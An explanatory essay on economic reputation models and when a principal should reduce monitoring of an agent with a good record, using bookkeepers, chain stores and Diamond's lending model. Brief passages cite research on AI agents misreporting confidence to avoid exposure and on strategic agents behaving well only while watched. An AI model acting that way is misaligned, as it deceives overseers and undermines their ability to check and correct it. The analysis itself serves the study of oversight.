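# Reputation models in economics and the declining monitoring of proven agents

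## When checking an agent is worth its cost

In economics, a principal is a person or organization that delegates a task and bears the result, and an agent is whoever does the task, such as an employee, a contractor or, more recently, an AI system. The principal usually cannot see everything the agent does, but she can learn more by spending money or time on checks, such as auditing accounts or rereading a draft. Economists call these checks monitoring when they go beyond the outcomes she would have seen anyway. In some economic models, the principal should check less as the agent's record of good work grows, while in others she should keep checking or even check more.

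Suppose a small employer (the principal) has a bookkeeper (the agent) who pays the suppliers and keeps the ledger. Each month she decides whether to spend an evening comparing his entries with the bank statements. He may be careless or dishonest by disposition. A lasting trait of this kind, which the principal cannot observe directly, is the agent's type. Or he may be an ordinary person who is tempted to take advantage when he notices that nobody reads the ledger. Economists use the term moral hazard for the temptation to act against the principal when she cannot see what the agent does.

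The employer's evidence is the agent's track record, which includes how his work has turned out and what past checks found. From it she estimates the probability that he is of a good type, and that probability is his reputation. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) uses the word similarly, for the public's belief about a firm's underlying quality. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) applies the idea of a hidden type to AI. Its model has a designer who does not know whether an AI system's objective matches her own and must choose how much discretion to give it.

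### The one-period rule

Take a single month and ignore the future. A review costs c. Without it, there is a probability p that the bookkeeper's work does harm, and the harm costs L. If harm is on its way, the review catches it in time with probability d. The employer gains from checking when

c < d × p × L.

Suppose a review costs $100 and a bad entry costs $10,000, so c = 1 and L = 100 in units of $100. With d = 0.8 and p = 0.05, the review saves 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 on average, four times its cost. The saving falls in proportion to p and equals the cost at p = 1/80, or 0.0125. A sensible employer skips the review when p is lower than that.

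Checks need to catch a loss in time because victims who discover it late often recover nothing. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which employees, managers or owners defrauded their own organisations. The victim got none of the money back in 56% of these cases and all of it in only 15%.

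Real reviews are seldom all or nothing. Suppose the employer chooses how many hours t to spend, at a cost of 1 an hour, and catches harm with probability 1 − e^(−t), so each further hour adds less than the last. She minimises t + p × L × e^(−t), where p is the chance of harm and L is the loss if she misses it. With L = 100, her best choice is t = ln(100p), as long as p is above 0.01. At p = 0.05 she reviews for 1.6 hours, and at p = 0.02 for 0.7 hours. The chance that harm occurs and she misses it is p × e^(−t), which is 0.01 in both cases, so a more reliable bookkeeper saves her reviewing time but does not lower the risk of undetected harm.

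*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the time that AI saves, also predicts that a better model does not change the rate of missed defects among people who check AI output, provided they judge the error rate correctly and still find checking worthwhile. The exact result depends on the shape of the detection curve, and with some other shapes, slightly more defects get through as models improve.

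Underestimating p, and so trusting the agent too much, does more harm than overestimating it. When the true p is 0.05, the employer's time and expected losses total 2.6 under her best policy. If she believes p is 0.01, she skips the review and the total rises to 5.0. If she believes p is 0.25, she reviews for 3.2 hours and the total is 3.4. The underestimate therefore adds 2.4 to the total, about three times the 0.8 that the overestimate adds.

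### How a good record lowers p

So far p has been a given number, but a track record can change it. Suppose a good bookkeeper never does harm and a bad one does harm in a fifth of all months. The employer initially believes the bookkeeper is good with probability r = 0.75, which is his reputation, so p = 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, the base case above. Suppose also that she learns of any harm by the end of the month, whether or not she reviews the books.

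Bayes' rule gives the new reputation after a month without harm. A good bookkeeper produces such a month for certain and a bad one with probability 0.8, so

new r = r / (r + (1 − r) × 0.8).

The odds that the agent is bad start at 1 to 3, and every clean month multiplies them by 0.8.

| Clean months | Reputation r | Probability of harm p | Expected saving from a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.050 | 4.0 |
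| 1 | 0.789 | 0.042 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.880 | 0.024 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.935 | 0.013 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 0.947 | 0.011 | 0.85 |

After eight clean months, a review is no longer worth its cost. The employer has applied the same rule throughout, but the evidence has changed p. When she stops reviewing, there is still a chance of about 1 in 19 that the bookkeeper is bad.

A clean record is stronger evidence of honesty when a bad agent would have been more likely to spoil it. In ACFE's cases, 88% of perpetrators had no known earlier charge or conviction for fraud. Even if every honest applicant has a clean record, such a record therefore multiplies the odds of a bad type by only about 0.88. For the employer, that lowers p from 0.050 to 0.045, a smaller drop than one clean month produces. The assumption that harm surfaces within the month is also optimistic, since the typical fraud in the survey ran for twelve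 months before detection.

### Three purposes of a check

The one-period rule counts only the harm that a review stops this month. A check can also teach the principal about the agent's type and deter an agent who would otherwise misbehave. Varas and colleagues build their model around these two benefits, which they call the informational and incentive roles of monitoring. A good record reduces the three benefits by different amounts, and much of the disagreement among the models comes from which benefit they emphasize.

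**Stopping harm.** This benefit is d × p × L, so it falls in proportion to p if L stays constant. Field evidence suggests that reviews limit harm. In ACFE's cases, frauds had a median loss of $84,000 and lasted 10 months where managers routinely reviewed accounts and transactions, compared with $186,000 and 18 months where they did not. Organisations that review also differ in other ways (small firms do it far less often), so reviews may not explain the whole gap. The survey also covers only frauds that happened, so it leaves out any that reviews deterred.

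Reviews can help an employer learn whether her bookkeeper is good or bad, a benefit that the one-period rule leaves out. In the table above, she learns nothing from them because all harm surfaces anyway. Suppose instead that only a quarter of it surfaces without a review. A bad bookkeeper then has a 0.95 probability of looking clean in an unreviewed month, and the employer needs 32 clean months without reviews to reach the threshold that took eight before. If she reviews every month, she needs nine. This faster learning justifies some checks that lose money in the month they are made.

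Learning about an agent's type becomes less valuable as the principal grows surer of it, but regains value if the type or the surroundings can change. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study a principal whose data depend on her past checks. If she considers only the current period, the historical data have no value to her. If she also checks to learn, she stays vigilant, and agents who foresee this commit fewer infractions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) concludes that as AI agents' errors on multi-step tasks become rare, the user's checks serve less to catch mistakes and more to keep her trust at the right level.

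A good record is weakest as a reason to stop checking when the checks serve to deter misconduct. Suppose a bookkeeper knows that his employer reviews the books every month. He will keep them clean if he is honest, but also if he is strategic and behaves well only when it serves his own ends. Since both types are equally likely to produce a clean month, Bayes' rule leaves the odds that he is honest unchanged, even after five years of perfect reviews. The employer has learned how likely he is to behave well under monitoring, but to decide whether to stop, she needs to know how likely he is to behave well without it.

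Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, work this out for a grant administrator who funds the same agency period after period. The agency is either committed to carrying out its projects or strategic, and a strategic agency diverts any advance that it knows to be free of audit. An audit programme costs c and inspects with some probability, and a completed project is worth b. Near the point where the administrator relaxes, a strategic agency behaves whenever the programme is in place, so the programme gains her b in exactly the cases where the agency is strategic. She is willing to pay for it while

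(1 − r) × b > c.

With b = 100 and c = 1, this condition holds up to a reputation of 0.99, whereas the employer in the table stopped checking at about 0.94. The detection probability no longer appears in the condition because the audit works here through the agency's fear of losing future grants. The probability only has to be high enough to create that fear.

In the equilibrium that Ablyatifov and Lukyanov construct, an agency that starts with a middling reputation either fails its first inspection and loses its funding, or passes and rises exactly to the threshold. From then on, the administrator audits only some advances. Both types of agency pass every later inspection, so she learns nothing more about which type she is dealing with, but the audits still prevent diversion in the projects they cover. If the agency values next period at 0.9 of this one and the programme inspects half the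 time, a strategic agency receives two advances in nine unaudited and diverts all of them, yet its record stays clean forever. The model allows no fines and no news from unaudited projects, and either would change the result. A bookkeeper's employer, for example, can learn something from her bank balance even without an audit.

Monitoring also shifts from learning to deterrence in other models. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) describes one by Bhaskar in which monitoring first screens out low types and then shapes the incentives of those who remain. Higher pay can substitute for deterrence. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023), when inspections are more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays the agent more, so that the agent still has a reason to follow the safety rules.

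### The delegation ratchet

An employer who comes to trust her bookkeeper usually gives him more authority as well as reviewing his work less. She lets him sign cheques, then choose suppliers, then run the payroll. A delegation ratchet is a pattern in which an agent's authority grows and monitoring falls after good performance, and neither change is easily reversed.

The delegation ratchet is easy to confuse with the ratchet effect, an older idea in economics. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed the almost universal habit in economic planning of using current performance to set future targets. A factory that beats its quota gets a higher quota next year, so its manager has a reason to hold back. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, examine whether this also discourages senior managers and executives. In a delegation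 ratchet, by contrast, good work earns the agent more freedom and less scrutiny, so he wants to look as good as he can, at least until he has the freedom.

Under the one-period rule, checking can become worthwhile again after it has stopped, so the rule does not produce a ratchet by itself. A single harmful entry in the bookkeeper's ninth month would reveal him as the bad type, p would jump to 0.2, and reviewing would again be worth sixteen times its cost. If principals fail to resume checking when p rises, something other than the rule has to explain it.

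A better record lowers p, which is a reason for fewer reviews, but the wider authority that comes with it raises L, which is a reason for more. In ACFE's cases the median loss was $50,000 when the perpetrator had served less than a year and $200,000 when he had served more than ten. These figures bear on L but don't show whether long-serving staff are more likely to steal, because the survey asked each examiner for the largest case he or she had recently investigated and included no honest employees. If L quadruples in the example, the threshold for p drops from 0.0125 to about 0.003, and an employer who stopped reviewing the books after eight clean months should start again. On the table's assumptions, she could stop after fourteen clean months. The six extra months offset a fourfold rise in L, which supports trusting a record, but this result depends entirely on the assumption that a bad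 bookkeeper gives himself away one month in five.

Falling monitoring may be the updating that Bayes' rule requires, or it may be complacency, meaning less monitoring than would be optimal given what the monitor knows. The two can look identical from outside. It is also unclear how to apply the rule of checking when pL exceeds the cost of a check if the loss L is enormous and its probability p is tiny. The expected loss pL may still far exceed that cost, while a clean record is very weak evidence about p.

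## Reputation games: why an agent protects a good name, and when it stops

A strategic bookkeeper keeps honest books only while honesty benefits him, so an employer who wants to check him less needs to know how long that will last. Game theorists worked out a basic answer in 1982 by studying a firm that wanted to look vicious rather than honest.

### The chain store game

A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. If he stays out, he gets 0 and the chain gets a, where a > 1. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival b, where 0 < b < 1. Or it can start a price war, which gives the chain −1 and the rival b − 1, a loss. Every rival sees what happened in the earlier towns.

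The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs, the chain cannot frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, although that seems the obvious strategy. In the last town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it shares. The rival in the second-to-last town can see that a fight there would not change what happens in the last one, so he enters and the chain shares again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares in all of them and earns nothing.

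Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, make the rivals slightly unsure which type of chain they face. With probability p the chain is tough, meaning it would rather fight than share even in a single town. Otherwise it is ordinary and has the payoffs above. The probability p is the chain's reputation.

In the equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), a tough chain always fights. An ordinary chain also fights while enough towns remain, because sharing once would expose it and every later rival would enter. When few towns remain, it fights only some of the time. A rival with n towns left, counting his own, stays out if

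p > b^n

and enters if p is smaller.

The rule comes from the rival's own sums. Entering pays him only if the chance of a fight is below b. Once the ordinary chain starts to waver, it randomises so that a fight with n towns left raises its reputation to exactly b^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a fight must then be p / b^(n−1), which falls below b when p falls below b^n. With b = 0.5 and a 1% chance that the chain is tough, the last few towns look like this:

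| Towns left | b^n | Chance that a rival who enters meets a fight | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0020 | 1 | stays out |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 1 | stays out |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.64 | stays out |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.32 | enters |

With seven towns left, an ordinary chain might not fight if challenged, but the rival there stays out because he still thinks a fight too likely. The next rival enters. An ordinary chain fights him with probability 0.31, and if it does, its reputation triples to about 3%. If it shares instead, the remaining five rivals all enter.

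With 100 towns and a = 2, a 1% doubt about its type lets an ordinary chain collect 2 in each of the first 94 towns, or 188 in all. It expects to net nothing from the last six. Without that doubt, it would have earned 0 overall. Reducing the doubt to one in a thousand makes little difference, since rivals start to enter with nine towns left instead of six. Kreps and Wilson also credit Paul Milgrom with the point that reputation can work even when every rival knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as the rivals are unsure what the others know.

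After 94 quiet towns, the chain's reputation is still 1%, because nobody has learned anything from a chain that nobody has challenged. A reputation strong enough to deter challenges also prevents the tests that could show whether the chain deserves it. Most early tests would have been as uninformative as reviews that a strategic bookkeeper expects. A test separates the types only when the ordinary chain has so little future left to protect that it might fail the test.

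For a principal, this suggests counting the times the agent had a reason to misbehave while someone was checking, rather than the months without a problem. Kreps and Wilson do not derive a rule for checking, however. Their rivals see every earlier fight without having to monitor the chain, and they enter the market to make money. The comparison also understates the risk from a bookkeeper, who can tamper with the ledger undetected if nobody checks him, whereas a chain that nobody challenges only keeps its profits.

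Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently reached similar conclusions. In their model, the firm loses money by fighting in any single market, but rivals suspect that it may follow a fixed rule, such as fighting every time. Firms also differ in how much a fight costs them. A firm that would fight with three markets left would also fight with thirty left, so a fight near the end is stronger evidence that the firm is inclined to fight than one near the start.

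In this version, entry may keep testing the firm and producing evidence however strong its reputation, because some rivals may have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are certain of a fight. A principal could get the same effect by auditing at random instead of on suspicion, although Milgrom and Roberts do not discuss audits.

These results hold only if the agent cares about later rounds. In Kreps and Wilson's game with a = 2, an ordinary chain that values the next town at less than a third of the present one gives in to the first rival who enters. Rivals then stay out only if there is more than a 50% chance that the chain is tough, whereas a 1% chance was enough before.

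### A trustee with five years to serve

In *Reputation Pays*, Salonen and Wiberg (1987) recast the chain-store game as a delegation problem. A board must fill a post each year for five years. A safe candidate gives the board 0.5 a year. An abler one gives it 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he really prefers its policy. For a single year, it would choose the safe candidate, because the abler one's expected value is only 1/3.

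Over five years, the board can hire the more able man even though he is probably the wrong type. A trustee of the wrong type gets 3 a year if he follows his own policy in the post, 2 if he follows the board's, and 1 if he is out of the post. He therefore gives up 1 now by following the board's policy, and he weighs that against his continuation value, which is what he expects to gain from the rest of the relationship. In the third year, he expects 4 from the last two years if he follows the board's policy and 2 if he is exposed, so he follows it. In the fourth year, he would lose only 1 by being exposed, which equals what he would gain by cheating, and he cheats half the time. In the fifth year, he has nothing to lose and follows his own policy if he still has the post.

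On these numbers, the board expects about 4.2 over the five years, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. Salonen and Wiberg remark that the board would do worse if it could see the trustee's type on the first day. It would get 5 from a good trustee, but two times out of three it would have to fall back on the safe candidate and get 2.5, for an average of 3.3.

The board in the example always sees which policy the trustee chose, at no cost, but the payoffs still give a rough estimate of what watching is worth. Suppose the trustee's conduct would otherwise stay hidden, and the board announces at the start of a year that it will not look that year. In any of the first three years, a trustee of the wrong type would choose the policy he prefers, so the board would have to use the safe candidate and lose 0.5. In the fourth year the loss is about 0.17, and in the fifth it is zero.

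Watching is therefore worth less towards the end because the trustee has fewer years ahead of him. His good record doesn't contribute to this decline, since both types behave perfectly for the first three years and his reputation stays at one in three. If he knew from the start that nobody would look in the fourth year, he would begin to cheat in the third, and the board would lose 0.5 from the announcement instead of 0.17.

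If the board secretly stopped monitoring the trustee during the first three years, it would lose nothing, because the trustee would still expect to be watched and would keep behaving well. A principal who always finds good conduct is bound to notice that they could save the effort of monitoring. This becomes a problem when the agent realizes it too, because an agent who suspects that no one is watching has less reason to behave well.

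A principal can also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, one rival gets repeated chances to enter, and the chain does not know whether he is relentless, meaning he would enter regardless of the losses. Each side bluffs and waits for the other to give up. In the continuous-time version with a = 2 and b = 0.5, a 1% chance that the chain is tough balances a 10% chance that the rival is relentless. If the rival's chance is above 10%, an ordinary chain's expected gain from its reputation is zero, and even a 5% chance halves what it would otherwise gain. If we treat the rival as a principal who may check regardless of cost, a modest reputation for stubbornness could remove much of the profit in bluffing. This is an extrapolation, since Kreps and Wilson's rival wants the market and has no interest in finding out the truth.

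### Cashing in

In the chain-store game, the store's reputation unravels because there is a last town. Advisers and bookkeepers often have no fixed last day, so if their good behaviour ends, it must be for another reason.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies a person who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show he is reliable only through his conduct, so even an enemy has a reason to give accurate and useful advice for a while. Sobel also describes when the adviser benefits from exploiting the trust he has built.

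The stakes can determine when an adviser betrays his client. Suppose he earns a fee of 1 each period and values the next period at 0.9 of the current one. Staying honest forever is then worth 10 to him, while betrayal pays s once and gets him dismissed. If s is 4 every period, he stays honest, and his record is as clean as a friend's. If the client then trusts him, on the strength of that record, with a decision on which betrayal pays 15, he will betray the client, since 15 exceeds the 10 he would get from staying honest.

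The prospect of larger stakes can also improve his conduct before they arrive. If he knows that the decision worth 15 will come in five periods, waiting for it is worth about 13 to him today, so he turns down any betrayal worth less than that. Good behaviour during a trial period may therefore result partly from what the client has promised to hand over afterwards. In this example she should check according to the stake, whatever his record, because a check that would expose the betrayal before he gained from it is useless to her at s = 4 and essential at s = 15. Sobel's theory is about trust and does not provide a schedule of checks.

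There is still a reasonable argument for letting the stakes grow. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models an informed adviser and a decision-maker who may be biased, and who therefore resembles an agent with delegated authority. One of the two chooses how much is at stake in each period. If the possible conflict between them is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is bad enough, the best equilibrium for both starts with small stakes and raises them. The larger the conflict, the smaller the initial stakes and the faster they grow. The prospect of losing the larger decisions still to come deters a biased decision-maker from showing her bias now.

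In this model, giving the decision-maker more authority after good conduct is a deliberate incentive, so the delegation ratchet need not be a failure of attention. But monitoring stays complete, because after every period the adviser learns what the decision-maker did. The model therefore explains why authority grows but not why monitoring declines. The largest decision also comes close to the end, and a biased decision-maker who reaches the last period has no reason left to restrain herself.

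*Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is imperfect. Because even honest advisers are then sometimes wrong, an opportunist can mislead investors repeatedly without their ever fully finding him out. If an honest adviser is wrong 20% of the time and an opportunist 40%, one wrong call halves the odds that the adviser is honest, but three correct calls more than restore them.

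An adviser in this position can alternate between honesty and deception. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy with two thresholds, borrowed from the way shops reorder stock. The adviser tells the truth until trust reaches the upper threshold, deceives until it falls below the lower one, then returns to telling the truth. If the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, an adviser whom people trust at 0.55 may be telling the truth or lying, depending on whether trust is rising or falling. A client who bases her checks on the current level of trust would treat both cases alike. She would learn more from whether trust has recently risen or fallen, though this is an inference from the policy, not a tested rule.

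Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in such models the agent typically builds trust early, then destroys it by exploiting it. They model a spy whose target knows he is an adversary but does not know whether he has secret information. The spy holds back his information for a while to look ignorant, and the target becomes less careful. An agent can therefore build a false record of incapacity as well as one of goodwill, and in both cases the quiet period makes the other side less careful.

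### What a patient agent can secure

The models so far each describe particular equilibria of particular games. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in 1989 and extended it to noisy observation in 1992. They consider a long-lived player who faces a succession of short-lived ones. If the short-lived players see even a small probability that he is a type committed to some course of action, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player can secure nearly the payoff he would get by publicly binding himself to that course.

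The proof works by counting, as the chain store shows. A rival enters only if he puts the chance of a fight at b or less. If the chain fights him anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies its reputation by at least 1/b. With b = 0.5, each fight at least doubles it, so six fights raise a reputation of 1% to at least 64%, and then no rival wants to enter. A chain that always fights will therefore face at most six challenges in any equilibrium, however long it operates.

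Let the chain now face rivals for ever, and let β be the value it puts on the next round relative to this one. In the worst case the six challenges come first, so its average payoff per round is at least

β^6 × a − (1 − β^6).

With a = 2, the guarantee is 1.82 for β = 0.99 but only 0.59 for β = 0.9. No equilibrium can give the chain less, because it could always imitate a tough chain instead. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) applies the same logic to customers who report on the quality of a service. The cost of building a reputation for truthful reports caps the share of false reports in any equilibrium.

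Fudenberg and Levine's theorem gives a guarantee to the agent. It implies that a patient agent can gain a lot by acting as if committed, which benefits the principal if the commitment is one she wants. The theorem doesn't show how much she should check to get this result, because it takes the flow of observations as given. Somebody has to be able to observe the agent's committed behavior, and if the signals are poor, beliefs take more rounds to adjust and the guarantee is weaker for any given degree of patience.

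The kind of reputation also matters. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) examine players who announce what they will do and want to be known for keeping their word. Their example is Archibald Cox Jr, whose default on promised bonuses in the early 1990s set off a mass departure of key staff from First Boston to Merrill Lynch. A patient player can secure a high payoff from a reputation for honesty when others are unsure which actions are open to him, but may get little when they know exactly what he can do. The announcements people most readily believe may not be the ones that would earn him most if they believed him.

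Kreps and Wilson doubted how far such results could be trusted, because they suspected that an analyst could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing the small initial uncertainty cleverly. Anyone who uses these models to justify a lighter inspection schedule is therefore relying on a guess about which committed types the other side imagines.

### How a good name wears out

In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), George Mailath and Larry Samuelson model firms that are either competent or inept. An inept firm cannot make an effort, while a competent one can but would rather not. Customers see only noisy results. A competent firm works hard so that customers will not mistake it for an inept one, and the model does not need a firm that always behaves well for it to imitate.

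This motive weakens as it succeeds. Take a good result to have probability 0.9 with effort and 0.6 without, and let customers expect competent firms to work. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Reputation for competence | After a good result | After a bad result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.90 | 0.931 | 0.692 | 0.239 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.032 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.003 |

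At a reputation of 0.999, a bad result does the firm almost no harm, so it stops working. Customers can foresee this, so they can't keep believing that competent firms always work. Mailath and Samuelson find that lasting effort becomes possible if firms may leave and others take over their names without customers noticing. If this happens with probability 0.05 each period and half the newcomers are competent, reputation can never start a period above 0.975. Even at that level, a bad result lowers it by about 0.07. Effort can continue if its cost to the firm is low enough, because customers always have a reason to look at the latest results.

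They also find that competent newcomers tend to buy an established name with an average reputation and build it up. A very good name appeals more to an inept buyer, who can profit from it while it lasts.

In Mailath and Samuelson's model, customers cannot choose how closely to monitor. The model still suggests that a principal has reason to resume checking whenever something behind the name may have changed, such as the owner, the person on the account, or the model behind an AI service. Such changes make the old record less valuable, but the possibility of them also helps keep a competent agent working hard.

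A strategic agent whose type never changes cannot keep a false reputation for commitment forever. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove this in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* for agents whose conduct others observe with noise. If such an agent did keep his reputation, the principal would become so sure of him that one bad result would hardly change her opinion, and he would gain by cheating. But cheating produces more bad results than commitment does, and a long enough record would show the difference. The probability she assigns to his being committed must therefore go to zero.

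This does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine, whose guarantee concerns the agent's total payoff as measured from the start. A patient agent may collect most of that payoff before his reputation fades.

A strategic agent who cheats only occasionally can keep a good reputation for a very long time. Suppose a committed bookkeeper has a bad month 2% of the time through ordinary mistakes, while a strategic bookkeeper has a 50% chance of a bad month when he cheats. If he cheats in one month out of ten, it takes about 82 months on average for the odds that he is committed to fall by a factor of 20. Monthly checks that raise the chance of a bad finding from 50% to 80% when he cheats shorten this to 37 months. If he cheats in only one month out of a hundred, the same loss of reputation takes more than 450 years without the checks and about 180 years with them.

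The theorem therefore provides little assurance about rare misconduct, and none if the evidence stops. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson assume that signals keep arriving whatever the principal does. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) point out in *The Confidence Game* that most of the reputation literature makes the same assumption. In the main exceptions, including Diamond's model of borrowers, monitoring is a choice.

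In Arghal and colleagues' model, a user learns how well an AI agent performs only if she gives it the task. The agent first reports how confident it is. An agent that expects to fail may report low confidence so that the user keeps the task and never sees it fail. The user also cannot count on honest reports in equilibrium. If she believed every report was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation.

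Their user stops getting evidence about the agent when she trusts it too little to delegate, but an employer can also stop getting evidence because she trusts the bookkeeper enough to stop checking his work. Unless his conduct comes to light some other way, his reputation then stays the same whatever he does.

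## Diamond's model: borrowers who earn the right not to be monitored

A lender is better placed than the bookkeeper's employer because she notices when a borrower fails to repay, even if she didn't monitor how he used the money. Diamond (1991) builds on this difference in *Monitoring and Reputation*, where lenders decide each period whether to pay for monitoring, and a borrower with a long enough record of repayment can borrow without it.

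In the model, monitored lending stands for bank loans. Unmonitored lending stands for bonds and commercial paper, which is short-term debt that a firm sells directly to investors. In his Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) explains why a bank usually does the monitoring. If 10,000 small investors each monitored the same borrower, they would do the same work 10,000 times.

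### The borrowers and the check

Each period a borrower needs one unit of money for a project. Lenders can earn a safe return of R elsewhere, so they lend only if they expect at least R back. There are three types of borrower, and only the borrower knows which he is:

- A safe borrower has a project that always returns G, which is more than R.
- A risky borrower has a project that returns B with probability π and otherwise nothing. B is larger than G, but the average return πB is less than R, so nobody would knowingly lend to him.
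- A chooser picks one of these two projects each period.

The loan has a face value r, the amount due at the end of the period. If the borrower pays less, the lender can destroy whatever the project earned, so every borrower who can pay does. A borrower whose project fails pays nothing and loses only his reputation. This cap on losses, called limited liability, tempts the chooser to gamble with the lender's money.

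The lender can pay a cost C to check what the borrower is doing. If a chooser has picked the risky project, the check reveals this with probability P, and the lender refuses the loan. The check never wrongly shows that a borrower has picked the risky project. The lender learns nothing from it about the other two types, who had no choice to make.

### When a chooser plays safe

Let V be the chooser's continuation value if his record stays clean. The safe project gives him G − r + V. The risky one gives him B − r + V, but only with probability π, because after a default nobody lends to him again. Without monitoring, he therefore picks the safe project if

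r ≤ (G − πB) / (1 − π) + V.

With monitoring, the gamble pays only if the check misses it and the project then succeeds. That has probability π(1 − P), which takes the place of π:

r ≤ (G − π(1 − P)B) / (1 − π(1 − P)) + V.

Expensive debt encourages gambling because a chooser who plays safe always pays r, while one who gambles pays it only when he wins. A chooser has less reason to gamble when his future is more valuable. Monitoring increases the first term on the right, so a chooser will accept a higher r before he gambles.

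This example uses R = 1.05, G = 1.3, B = 1.9, π = 0.5, P = 0.5 and C = 0.06. Borrowers discount income by a factor of 0.6 per period, and the last period is far off. At the start, 40% of borrowers are safe, 40% are choosers and 20% are risky.

The first term is then (1.3 − 0.95) / 0.5 = 0.70 without monitoring and (1.3 − 0.475) / 0.75 = 1.10 with it. Lenders need at least 1.05 on an unmonitored loan and 1.11 on a monitored one, so a chooser with no future gambles in both cases, even though the safe project returns 1.3 and the risky one only 0.95 on average. Monitoring deters a chooser from gambling only if he has something to lose in the future.

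### How the record ends the monitoring

If choosers play safe, only the risky borrowers default, and they do so half the time. Since 20 of every 100 borrowers are risky, lenders are repaid on 90% of loans in period 1. They break even at a face value of 1.05 / 0.9 = 1.167 without monitoring and 1.11 / 0.9 = 1.233 with it. The number of risky borrowers then falls from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5, while the other 80 keep clean records. The face value falls as the risky borrowers drop out.

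The continuation value has to be worked out backwards. A borrower with a very long clean record pays about 1.05 and keeps 0.25 a period, and that income is worth 0.6 × 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.375. At the end of period 4 his future is worth slightly less, 0.368, because his face value has not quite finished falling. The earlier values follow:

- End of period 3: 0.6 × (1.3 − 1.066 + 0.368) = 0.361
- End of period 2: 0.6 × (1.3 − 1.144 + 0.361) = 0.310
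- End of period 1: 0.6 × (1.3 − 1.175 + 0.310) = 0.261

Adding these to 0.70 and 1.10 gives the highest face value at which a chooser still plays safe.

| Period | Risky share among clean records | Face value, no check | Limit, no check | Face value, with check | Limit, with check | Lender monitors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 1.167 | 0.961 | 1.233 | 1.361 | yes |
| 2 | 11.1% | 1.112 | 1.010 | 1.175 | 1.410 | yes |
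| 3 | 5.9% | 1.082 | 1.061 | 1.144 | 1.461 | yes |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.066 | 1.068 | – | – | no |

In the first three periods, a chooser plays safe only if lenders monitor him, and otherwise gambles. In period 4, the face value of an unmonitored loan falls just below its limit, and lenders can stop monitoring him from then on. They could not have skipped the early monitoring and charged more instead. With choosers gambling, only 70% of first-period loans would be repaid, so lenders would need 1.05 / 0.7 = 1.50. That is more than even a safe project returns, so nobody would get a first loan without monitoring.

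The chooser now borrows cheaply because most of the risky borrowers who shared his rating have gone, and he would lose those cheap loans if he defaulted. The lender has not learned that he is honest, since choosers and safe borrowers have identical records. Because only risky borrowers drop out, choosers actually make up a larger share of the clean records in period 4 (48%) than at the start (40%).

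The value of a check therefore follows a different path than under the one-period rule, where it shrank with every clean month. In Diamond's model, a check that keeps choosers honest raises the lender's expected repayment by their share of the pool × (1 − π) × r. This gain is 0.247 in period 1 and 0.269 in period 3, both more than four times the cost of the check, and zero in period 4.

In those first three periods every chooser plays safe, so the check never catches anybody and a lender could save money by secretly skipping it, as the board could with its trustee. Diamond rules this out by assuming that lenders can commit to the check before the borrower chooses, and that the borrower can see that they have.

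The prospect of no longer being monitored also helps keep the borrower honest, because he pays for the monitoring through a higher face value on his debt. If lenders were going to monitor him forever, his future would be worth at most 0.6 × 0.19 / 0.4 = 0.285, instead of 0.375.

*Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) presents an earlier version of the theory, without monitoring. In it, choosers may gamble while they are young and face high interest rates, then switch to safe projects if they haven't defaulted. If choosers are too few to affect interest rates and the other numbers from the example stay the same, a chooser gambles in each of the first three periods, and only one in eight reaches period 4 without a default. With monitoring, all of them do. Monitoring therefore makes choosers behave well before reputation is strong enough to make them do so.

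### Why middling borrowers get the most monitoring

In Diamond's model, a borrower's credit rating is the share of risky borrowers among people with the same record. In his example, when at least 40% of the pool are choosers, the outcome depends on this share. If it is below about 3%, reputation is enough and nobody monitors. Between about 3% and 29%, lenders monitor and choosers play safe. Above about 29%, lenders refuse to lend.

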